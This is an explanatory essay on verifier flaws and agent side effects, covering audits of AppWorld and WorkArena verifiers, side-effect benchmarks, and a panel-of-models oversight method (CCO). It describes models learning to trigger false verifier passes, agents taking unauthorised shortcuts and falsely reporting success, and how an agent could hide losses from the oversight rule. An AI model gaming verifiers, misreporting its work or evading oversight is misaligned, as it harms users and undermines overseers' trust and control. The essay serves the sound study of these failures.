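The pattern of a verifier's mistakes matters more than their number. Egashira and colleagues trained small language models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty verifiers. Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final result, while systematic false passes did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, it was soon accepting nearly everything, and the models stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. A verifier that rarely made this kind of mistake early in training could still cause a collapse, because the models learned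 to trigger it.

### One mistake at a time

Abrich's method comes from mutation testing, in which engineers deliberately put bugs into a program to see whether its tests catch them. Abrich took the benchmarks' own solutions, changed one thing in each by hand, ran the altered solution and graded it with the unmodified verifier. The audit covered 48 AppWorld tasks (three variants of each of 16 templates) and 39 WorkArena tasks from 13 templates.

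Some edits left work out or changed a requested value. For example, the agent in the edited run might claim success without doing anything, or skip its last write (any action that creates, changes or deletes stored data). In other edited runs, the agent completed the task and then added a side effect. In AppWorld the side effect was always a repeat of the last write, and in WorkArena it was a value in a form field that the task didn't mention.

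Repeating an action doesn't always change the end state. Liking a song twice, for example, may have the same result as liking it once, and a verifier that passes such a run is correct. Abrich therefore inspected the end state separately before each of these verdicts. For AppWorld, this check compared how many rows had been added, changed or removed in each database table. For WorkArena, it read the saved record. A pass counted as a confirmed false pass only if the check found the planted mistake.

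| Planted mistake | Runs graded | Rejected | Other passes | Confirmed false passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, missing or wrong work | 168 | 168 | 0 | 0 |
| WorkArena, missing or wrong work | 93 | 84 | 9 | 0 |
| AppWorld, repeated write | 48 | 9 | 33 | 6 |
| WorkArena, extra field, one check after submission | 36 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

The nine WorkArena passes with missing work were harmless because the form already had the requested value by default. In the 33 other AppWorld passes, the repeat did not increase the number of writes counted. These were probably harmless too, but the check counted writes without comparing their values, so Abrich left them unconfirmed.

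The six false passes in AppWorld came from two templates, the dinner payments and a task about a music queue. Repeating the write changed data in five of the 16 templates, and the verifiers caught the change in the other three of those five. Two of five templates is a fairer summary than six of 48 runs, because variants of a template nearly always received the same verdict.

### The fourth payment request

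Suppose that in the dinner task Ann owes 20 dollars, Ben 25 and Cara 30. The correct run sends each of them one payment request. The edited run sends Cara's request twice, so she also gets an extra notification.

The verifier collects the new requests in a lookup table with one entry per receiver and compares it with the expected shares. The second request to Cara goes into the same entry as the first, so the lookup table still has three correct entries. The tests also check which database tables changed and whether the agent edited or deleted old requests. None of them counts the new requests, so the duplicate passes all four tests. The music task has a similar fault, because its tests treat the queue as a set and count each song once however often the agent added it.

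The lookup table is a coarse description of the database. It is enough to check whether Cara's request has the right amount, but it lacks the information needed to tell one request from two, just as the robot's senses could not distinguish a safe room from one full of poison gas.

Abrich repaired copies of the tests by adding counts. The agent had to create exactly one new request per coworker who still owed money, and the music queue had to grow by exactly the requested number of songs. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs. AppWorld's guide for task authors already recommends such counts, but these two templates lacked them.

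Abrich also tried the repair on 13 older agent runs that the original tests had passed, and the repaired tests passed them all. In one run, the agent had started playing music without being asked, and both versions of the tests missed it because counting the songs in the queue doesn't detect playback. The repair misses side effects it wasn't written to check, just as a penalty for broken vases doesn't cover electrical sockets.

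### A warning that disappears with the page

A script on WorkArena's form pages sets a flag if any field outside the task changes. But the script stores the flag in the page, so the flag is lost when submitting the form loads a new page. In all 36 valid comparisons, the verifier found no flag after submission and passed both the correct run and the run that changed an extra field.

These 36 comparisons cover 12 fields on two kinds of form, with three runs for each field. Abrich had planned 84 comparisons, but the other 48 are not evidence for or against the verifier. Of those, 27 failed a configuration check because serial numbers changed, and in 21 the extra field was hidden or disabled.

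The software that runs WorkArena can also call the verifier after every step. An agent that fills in a field and submits the form in a single step still gets only one check, after the submission. Abrich therefore tested a stricter arrangement with a check after each field entry:

| Extra field | When the agent filled it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | First | Caught in all 12 runs |
| Drop-down menu | Last | Caught in all 4 runs |
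| Text, or a link to another record | Last | Full reward in all 8 runs |

The likely reason is that a browser reports a change to a drop-down menu immediately, but reports a change to a text field only when the user leaves it. If the agent edits a text field last, it leaves the field by clicking submit, and the flag disappears with the page before the verifier can read it. In separate runs, Abrich read the flag just before submission, and the results fit this explanation. A repaired copy that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

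AppWorld failed because its tests had no count, which is an ordinary omission. WorkArena's designers had thought of the right side effect, but their check failed because it no longer had the evidence it needed. Asking a second person to list possible side effects might have fixed AppWorld's problem but not WorkArena's.

### How much the contrast proves

All 42 confirmed false passes involved side effects, and none of the 261 runs with missing or wrong work was a false pass. This supports the claim that the side-effect half is harder to specify, as R_env was for the household robot.

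The contrast is weaker than the numbers suggest, because Abrich read the verifiers' source code before writing the edits and could target visible gaps. Abrich acknowledges that the result partly reflects this choice of where to look. Abrich does not estimate how often these verifiers are wrong, and tested only one side effect in AppWorld, repeating the last write. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Abrich founded and runs a company that makes tools for checking whether automated actions had their intended effect.

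An earlier version of Abrich's own test program also had a fault. The program that filled in the forms shared a settings object with the verifier and overwrote the serial number the verifier expected, so nine runs with the wrong serial number passed. Abrich counted them as confirmed false passes, but later found the fault by reading the code, withdrew those results and reran the experiment with separate settings.

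A 2026 preprint by Sun, which Abrich cites, provides some independent support. Sun altered the final states of correct runs in three benchmarks, including AppWorld. The benchmarks' own evaluators rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations. The ten they missed were all side effects in one benchmark, ToolSandbox. Sun's AppWorld sample contained no side effects of this kind.

Neither audit gives an example of the postcondition and the frame condition failing together. AppWorld's tests missed Cara's second request, but only the frame condition was supposed to catch it. The postcondition was correct, since all three coworkers had received the right request. A joint failure would be, for example, a run that asks Ben for the wrong amount, sends Cara two requests and still passes. Abrich's edited runs each contained a single planted mistake, so the audit was not designed to find such a case and can't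 show whether errors in the two conditions are correlated.

### Whether agents would learn to send duplicates

Abrich lists three published training methods, CANOPY, Entropy-Preserving RL and ProCredit, that each use 90 AppWorld tasks. The released training set also has 90 tasks, including the three dinner tasks. All three methods calculate rewards from the test results, so under their published formulas a duplicate gets the same reward as a correct run.

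An agent gets the same reward whether or not it sends the duplicate request. The models that wrote "python" could score well without getting the sum right, whereas an agent that sends a duplicate has already done the whole task. Training on this reward gives an agent no reason to start sending duplicates, but it also won't stop an agent that already does. Abrich trained no models, so nobody has yet observed either effect on these tasks.

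In 29 of 249 published AppWorld test runs from 2024 in which an agent created a payment request, the agent repeated the call with the same contents. In six of these, the database ended up with two identical requests. All 29 runs failed, so the benchmark did not wrongly pass any of them. Nine failed partly because a test required exactly one new request.

A lost reply is one common cause of duplicate actions. If an agent sends a payment and the connection times out, it can't tell whether the payment went through. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tests agents on such faults in a simulated set of services. When the write had gone through and only the reply was lost, leading models told to act exactly once checked before retrying, and duplicated the write in 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still on its way, the check found nothing, the agents tried again, and 56% of runs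 ended with a duplicate. When the network itself delivered a request twice, the figure was 74%. Across the study, agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something.

A better reward could not fully solve this problem. Li proves that if a request may arrive arbitrarily late, no policy of checking and retrying can both guarantee that the task gets done and rule out duplicates. A penalty could make an agent wait longer or ask a person, but it can't reveal whether the first payment is still on its way. Changing the services worked better. When every write accepted a unique key, which lets a service recognise and ignore a repeated request, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%.

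### Benchmarks that measure side effects directly

Abrich tested verifiers on planted mistakes, so the audit doesn't measure how often agents cause side effects on their own. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures that rate for 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a set of permitted writes, and every other write counts as unauthorised, apart from some routine bookkeeping. Eleven models made unauthorised writes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal.

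The second figure includes 45 tasks in which the request is ambiguous, such as forwarding Alice's email when she has sent two with the same subject. The agent should ask which one the user means, so any write counts as unauthorised, and there is no goal for it to fail. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised write. Task success was a poor guide to how often a model made unauthorised writes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both met the goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised writes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%.

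Telling the agents to confirm before acting reduced unauthorised writes by 52–71% in three models, but it also lowered their goal completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points. Designers face the same trade-off when they raise λ. The permitted set is also a human judgement. Three people who had not worked on the benchmark reviewed disputed or sample writes. They reached a clear majority on 78 writes and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those, but they reached no majority on others.

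*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that a side effect can be a shortcut. One task asks for a script that appends the contents of one file to another, but doesn't append them again if someone runs it twice. An agent met the second requirement by emptying the source file, which the user had never asked it to change. The agent passed the task's test, but a separate test for this particular harm detected the damage. If developers trained on the task test alone, an agent that found the shortcut easier than the careful solution would pass more often by using it. Training could then favour this side effect, unlike the duplicate payment request.

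Four leading models completed 95.1% of the 150 tasks in this benchmark, but only 37.0% without causing the harm being tested for. Chen and colleagues had language models reword ordinary tasks until an agent both succeeded and did damage, and then kept the best examples, so these figures don't estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary work. Each task also tests for only one harm, so an agent could cause a different one and still count as safe.

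The verifier in *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) compares the whole database before and after a run, so it doesn't need a list of harms. The run scores zero if the task's assertions don't account for every change, including the number of new records. The only exceptions are changes confined to fields on an explicit ignore list, such as timestamps. A fourth payment request would therefore fail even if nobody had thought to check for duplicates.

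The stricter rule also changes what happens when a designer forgets something. If AppWorld's designers forget to count requests, a faulty run passes unnoticed. Under the stricter rule, a designer who forgets that a task legitimately updates a second table will see correct runs fail, and will probably find the mistake when first testing the reference solution. Abrich suggests a similar comparison of whole end states, possibly as a penalty in the training reward, but warns that some fields vary for good reasons and some tasks have several valid outcomes.

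Even this comparison covers only what the database records. Pysklo and colleagues ignore notifications when grading, although a second reminder to pay for dinner is a side effect that Cara would notice.

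## Calibrated Collective Oversight, a penalty built from a panel of language models

AppWorld's verifiers check a run after it has finished, so they can't stop a duplicate payment request from going out. Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO) instead has a panel of language models score everything the agent could do next before each action. The differences between the scores form an impact penalty, and the harm that follows determines the penalty weight λ. Overman and Bayati proposed the method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (May 2026) as a way for weaker models to supervise a stronger one.

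### From scores to a penalty

In each situation, one of the available actions serves as the baseline, a₀. The penalty on any other action adds up how far its scores lie from the baseline's:

PENALTY(a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

Here qᵢ(a) is the score that overseer i gives to action a. The agent picks the action with the highest U(a) − λ · PENALTY(a), where U(a) measures how well the action serves the task. If there is a tie, it picks the baseline. The formula follows AUP, but AUP's scores measure what the agent could still achieve, while a CCO overseer can score anything, such as how honest an action is.

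As an example with made-up numbers, suppose an agent in a text game needs a horse. Two overseers rate each option from 0 to 10, one for harmlessness and the other for honesty.

| Option | Task score | Harmlessness | Honesty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the horse (baseline) | 4 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Lie to the owner | 7 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Steal the horse | 10 | 4 | 3 | 11 |

With no penalty, the agent steals the horse. It lies to the owner if λ is between 0.5 and 0.6, and pays if λ is 0.6 or higher.

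### Three updates of λ

The designer doesn't need to know these thresholds. After each action, someone observes a loss between 0 and 1, and λ changes by a simple rule:

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η · (loss − α)

The target α is the average loss the designer will accept, and η sets the step size. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of rule to adjust how much risk robots and trading programs take.

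In the example, lying and stealing each cause a loss of 1. The target is 10%, η is 0.1 and λ starts at 0.45. The agent faces the same choice repeatedly.

| Update | λ before | Total for buying / lying / stealing | Choice | Loss | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 4 / 4.75 / **5.05** | Steals | 1 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 4 / **4.30** / 4.06 | Lies | 1 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.63 | **4** / 3.85 / 3.07 | Buys | 0 | 0.62 |

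After that, λ falls by 0.01 with every purchase. When it reaches 0.59, the agent lies again and λ jumps to 0.68. Nine purchases later, λ is back at 0.59 and the agent lies again. It therefore lies one time in ten, the full rate the target allows, although it could have bought the horse every time.

This back-and-forth is a general property of the rule. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) studies the same kind of update for statistical predictions. With a fixed step size, the threshold moves after every observation, so the error rate keeps fluctuating from moment to moment even when conditions are stable. Steps that shrink over time can let the threshold settle, but they control the long-run error rate less tightly.

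### The guarantee and its conditions

Let λ̄ be a weight at which the agent picks the baseline in every situation, and λ₀ the starting weight, which must be no higher than λ̄ + η. After n steps,

average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / n

In the horse example, λ̄ is 0.6, so the bound is 10% plus 2.5/n, which is 12.5% after a hundred steps and 10.25% after a thousand. The guarantee holds for any situations, even ones chosen to cause trouble.

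The proof is short. Over n steps, λ changes by η times the total loss minus αn. λ can't rise far above λ̄, because there the agent picks the baseline, which incurs no loss, and λ falls. The total loss therefore can't exceed αn by much.

Overman and Bayati need three main conditions for this bound. The baseline must never cause a loss, someone must observe the exact loss after every step, and every action except the baseline must have a nonzero penalty. The second condition can be relaxed somewhat. If losses are observed up to D steps late, the bound grows by D/n, and random errors that average to zero add a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. Errors that are consistently too high or too low can weaken the bound even in long runs.

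The first condition can fail because doing nothing is not always safe, as with the driver who lets go of the wheel. Lekeufack and colleagues write that a safe decision rule may not exist and that finding one requires knowledge of the field. They simulated a robot crossing a crowded square among recorded pedestrians. One planner stopped the robot whenever it could find no safe path, and pedestrians sometimes ran into the stationary robot.

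The bound is also only an upper limit. An agent that never meets a harmful option has a loss rate of zero, although the lay summary of *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes the method as guaranteed to converge to the target. For such an agent, λ keeps falling and can drop below zero because the basic rule has no floor, which turns the penalty into a reward for departing from the baseline. A floor at zero prevents this without weakening the upper limit, and Overman and Bayati used one in an experiment.

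### Where misspecification returns

How large λ has to be depends on the panel. Overman and Bayati prove that the agent never picks a harmful action if

λ ≥ B / κ

B is the largest gain in task score that any action offers over the baseline, and κ is the smallest penalty on any harmful action. Suppose B is 6. If the overseers distinguish harmful actions from the baseline well enough for κ to be 3, a λ of 2 is enough. If κ is 0.1, the bound on λ rises to 60. At that weight, a harmless action whose scores differ from the baseline's by one point loses 60 points, and the agent can do little other than the baseline.

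Errors in the scores can reduce κ by up to twice their combined size, because the overseers can misjudge both the action and the baseline. Suppose accurate scores would give a κ of 3, and each of five overseers can be wrong by up to 0.2 points. The combined error can reach 1, so κ may be as low as 1, which would raise the bound from 2 to 6. If each overseer can be wrong by 0.3 points, κ may be zero, and the formula no longer gives a safe weight.

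Suppose the agent could also win the horse with loaded dice, for a task score of 8, and the overseers rate the game 9 and 9, the same as an honest purchase. The game incurs no penalty, so its total is 8 at every λ and the agent always prefers it to buying. If someone records the cheating as a loss, the feedback only raises λ, by 0.09 each time and without limit, so the agent keeps cheating. The rising λ rules out only options that the panel scored differently from the baseline, including harmless ones. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because it requires a nonzero penalty on the dice game.

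The formula also penalises actions that the overseers consider better than the baseline. If the agent could buy the horse and tip the stable boy, for a task score of 5 and ratings of 10 and 10, the penalty would be 2. At a λ of 0.62, the total would be 3.76, and the agent would buy the horse without the tip. The combined score measures how different an action looks from the baseline, with approval counting as much as concern, although the lay summary calls it a measure of how risky the action looks.

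AUP counts gains to discourage agents from seeking power, but a high honesty score isn't a sign of power. It could mean the agent has learned to please the overseers, which would justify some suspicion, but the formula doesn't distinguish flattery from honesty.

### Two text games

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or killing. At each step, the agent chose among about five actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how well each served the game's goals. Five overseers, all instances of the weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the actions for harm, honesty, respect for other people's autonomy, fairness and trust.

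The games have no do-nothing action, so the baseline was whichever action had the fewest ethical violations. The loss was the number of violations beyond that minimum. An agent that had to choose among five bad actions therefore had zero loss if it took the least bad one. The loss can exceed 1 when an action breaks several rules, although the theorem assumes losses between 0 and 1.

They ran each setting ten times in each of two games, for 100 steps, with λ starting at zero and η at 0.1.

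| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the agent with the 15% target earned about as much reward as the agent with no penalty and committed two-fifths fewer violations. In *Pendragon Rising*, the 10% target reduced violations by 73% but also reduced the reward by 24%. In both games, the agent with the 5% target slightly exceeded it, which Overman and Bayati attribute to the short runs. The theorem allows a much larger overshoot. If λ̄ were 0.8, the bound after 100 steps would be 14%.

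The close match with the targets is weaker evidence than it looks. With these settings and no floor on λ, adding up the updates shows that the average loss equals the target plus a tenth of the final λ. If λ ends a run between 0 and 0.3, the average loss will therefore be within 3 percentage points of the target, however good or bad the panel's scores are. By the same arithmetic, an average loss of 12.7% with a target of 15% would mean that λ ended at about −0.23, so the agent was by then earning points for leaving the baseline.

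The rewards are better evidence of the panel's quality, because a panel that identifies the harmful actions leaves the agent free to take the others. But the experiment didn't include a comparison with a panel that scored at random under the same rule for λ, which would have shown how much of the reward the overseers' judgement preserved.

### Who counted the violations

MACHIAVELLI comes with its own annotations of unethical acts, but according to the appendix, Overman and Bayati had Sonnet 4.5 count the violations, using the benchmark's list of 13 categories. These calls were separate from the ones that rated the actions for the game, but the same model supplied the task scores, the losses and the choice of baseline. The table therefore reports the rates of violations that Sonnet 4.5 recognised. The 0% for always taking the baseline follows from the definitions, since the baseline is the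 action to which Sonnet 4.5 assigned the fewest violations.

One blind spot in that model could affect all three parts at once. If Sonnet 4.5 doesn't classify a subtle betrayal as a violation, it may rate the betrayal highly for the game, record no loss, and make the betrayal the baseline, where the penalty is zero by definition. If the overseers do detect the betrayal, they give it low scores and an honest alternative high ones. The honest action is then far from the baseline and gets a large penalty, so more accurate scoring by the panel pushes the agent harder towards the betrayal.

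The overseers came from the same company as the agent, too, and models from one company tend to make similar mistakes. Nobody has measured how often the models made the same mistake in the two games, and Sonnet 4.5 may have counted most violations correctly. But the experiment can't reveal an error that the agent and the scorer share.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, kept the two roles more separate on the same benchmark. They trained classifiers to recognise killing, deception and other unethical acts, and used them to steer agents in ten games the classifiers had not seen. The classifiers were right 88.8% of the time on average. Mujtaba and colleagues then scored the agents with the benchmark's own annotations.

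With random play set at 100, an agent without steering scored 162 for killing. An agent that followed the classifier scored 50, and one that could consult the annotations scored 30. Part of the gap between 50 and 30 probably comes from the classifier's mistakes, which would not have shown up if the classifier had also done the scoring. The steering and the scoring aren't fully independent, because the classifiers were trained on the same kind of annotations from other games. If those annotations consistently miss something, both will miss it.

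### Changing the panel and the baseline

Overman and Bayati ran a second experiment on software tasks in which they knew which pieces of work contained deliberate flaws. The share of flawed work that got through stayed close to or below each target. They also varied the design in this setting. With a target of 10%, the rate was 12.2% with one overseer, 10.8% with three and 9.7% with ten. Across four ways of choosing the baseline, the rate was between 9.8% and 11.1%. They conclude that the method doesn't need an oracle to specify the baseline.

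That is true of the rate, because if a different baseline doubles all the penalties, λ settles at about half its former value and the rate stays the same. But the comparisons measure only how much flawed work got through, not how much useful work was lost with each panel or baseline. They also don't test a baseline that itself causes harm, a case the theorem excludes.

Earlier work separates the two questions more clearly. Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a program that traded shares using predictions and had a limit on its yearly losses. It stayed within the limit even when the predictions were slightly worse than useless, but it earned good returns only when they were informative. Lekeufack and colleagues state that they give no guarantee on utility. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) reports the same division for a related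 method, which decides when a simpler model can stand in for another. The bound on errors holds for any score, and the quality of the score affects how many cases the simpler model can take over.

### What feedback corrects

The household robot's designer had to find a useful λ by trial and error, and could miss the safe range without noticing. CCO removes much of this trial and error by adjusting λ automatically. If λ starts too low, losses raise it, and if it starts too high, it falls. CCO can also adapt λ to changes that no fixed value would suit.

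Overman and Bayati tested this in a gridworld where animals are common in summer and scarce in winter. An agent crosses the grid and does harm by stepping on squares with animals. They compared CCO with AUP at a fixed λ of 0.2, using the same penalty for both. When both agents did harm on about 23% of steps, CCO earned 70 points and the fixed version earned 62, and CCO's harm rate varied much less from run to run. In a sample winter run, the fixed agent waited in one place for up to 33 steps, although there were few animals to harm, while the CCO agent never waited for more than 12 steps.

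In the same gridworld, the loss was 1 if a step harmed any animals, however many. Over the two sample runs, one in summer and one in winter, the CCO agent's total harm was 116 and the fixed agent's was 107. CCO did less harm in summer and much more in winter, when it also explored more of the grid. Overman and Bayati regard this as the right trade, and it may be, but the feedback didn't include the number of animals harmed at each step.

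### The loss signal as a third proxy

CCO therefore depends on three proxies for what people want: the task score, the panel's scores and the loss. An error in the loss undermines the correction of the other two. Suppose the target is 5% and the judge who records the losses misses half of all violations. The rule holds the recorded rate near 5%, so the true rate is about 10%. If the judge misses one kind of violation entirely, λ falls after every instance of it, just as it does after a harmless step. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that in practice reliable labels may be rare, or the labels may come from a judge that makes mistakes.

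A loss signal can still be a better proxy than an objective or a penalty, because the person who records it has seen what happened. A designer who forgot about odourless gas when writing the penalty may hear about it later from the neighbours. Complaints, refunds and hospital visits don't depend on what the designer thought of in advance, so their errors are less likely to coincide with those of the objective. In the text games, however, Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations in every available action before the agent chose one, so the loss was another forecast by the same model that had rated the actions for the game.

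Hindsight also fails when damage takes years to appear, as with the plant's slow poison, or when the agent hides it. An agent that plans ahead would gain from hiding a loss, since λ falls whenever a step looks harmless. The agents in these experiments had no such incentive because they chose one action at a time.

Overman and Bayati say that their method is not well suited to rare catastrophes and should work alongside monitoring of individual actions. A perfect judge would not remove this problem, because the rule raises λ only after something has gone wrong, and no single loss can count for more than 1. If λ̄ is 2, λ starts at zero and η is 0.1, the theorem allows the equivalent of 21 full losses on top of the target rate, however low the designer sets the target, and any one of those losses could be a catastrophe.

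A robot can meet a target for average distance and still collide with someone. Lekeufack and colleagues wanted their robot to stay at least two metres from the nearest person on average as it crossed a crowded square. With a step size of 50, it kept an average distance of 3.3 metres but still hit someone, because λ rose too slowly when people came close. With step sizes of 100 or more, it crossed without a collision.
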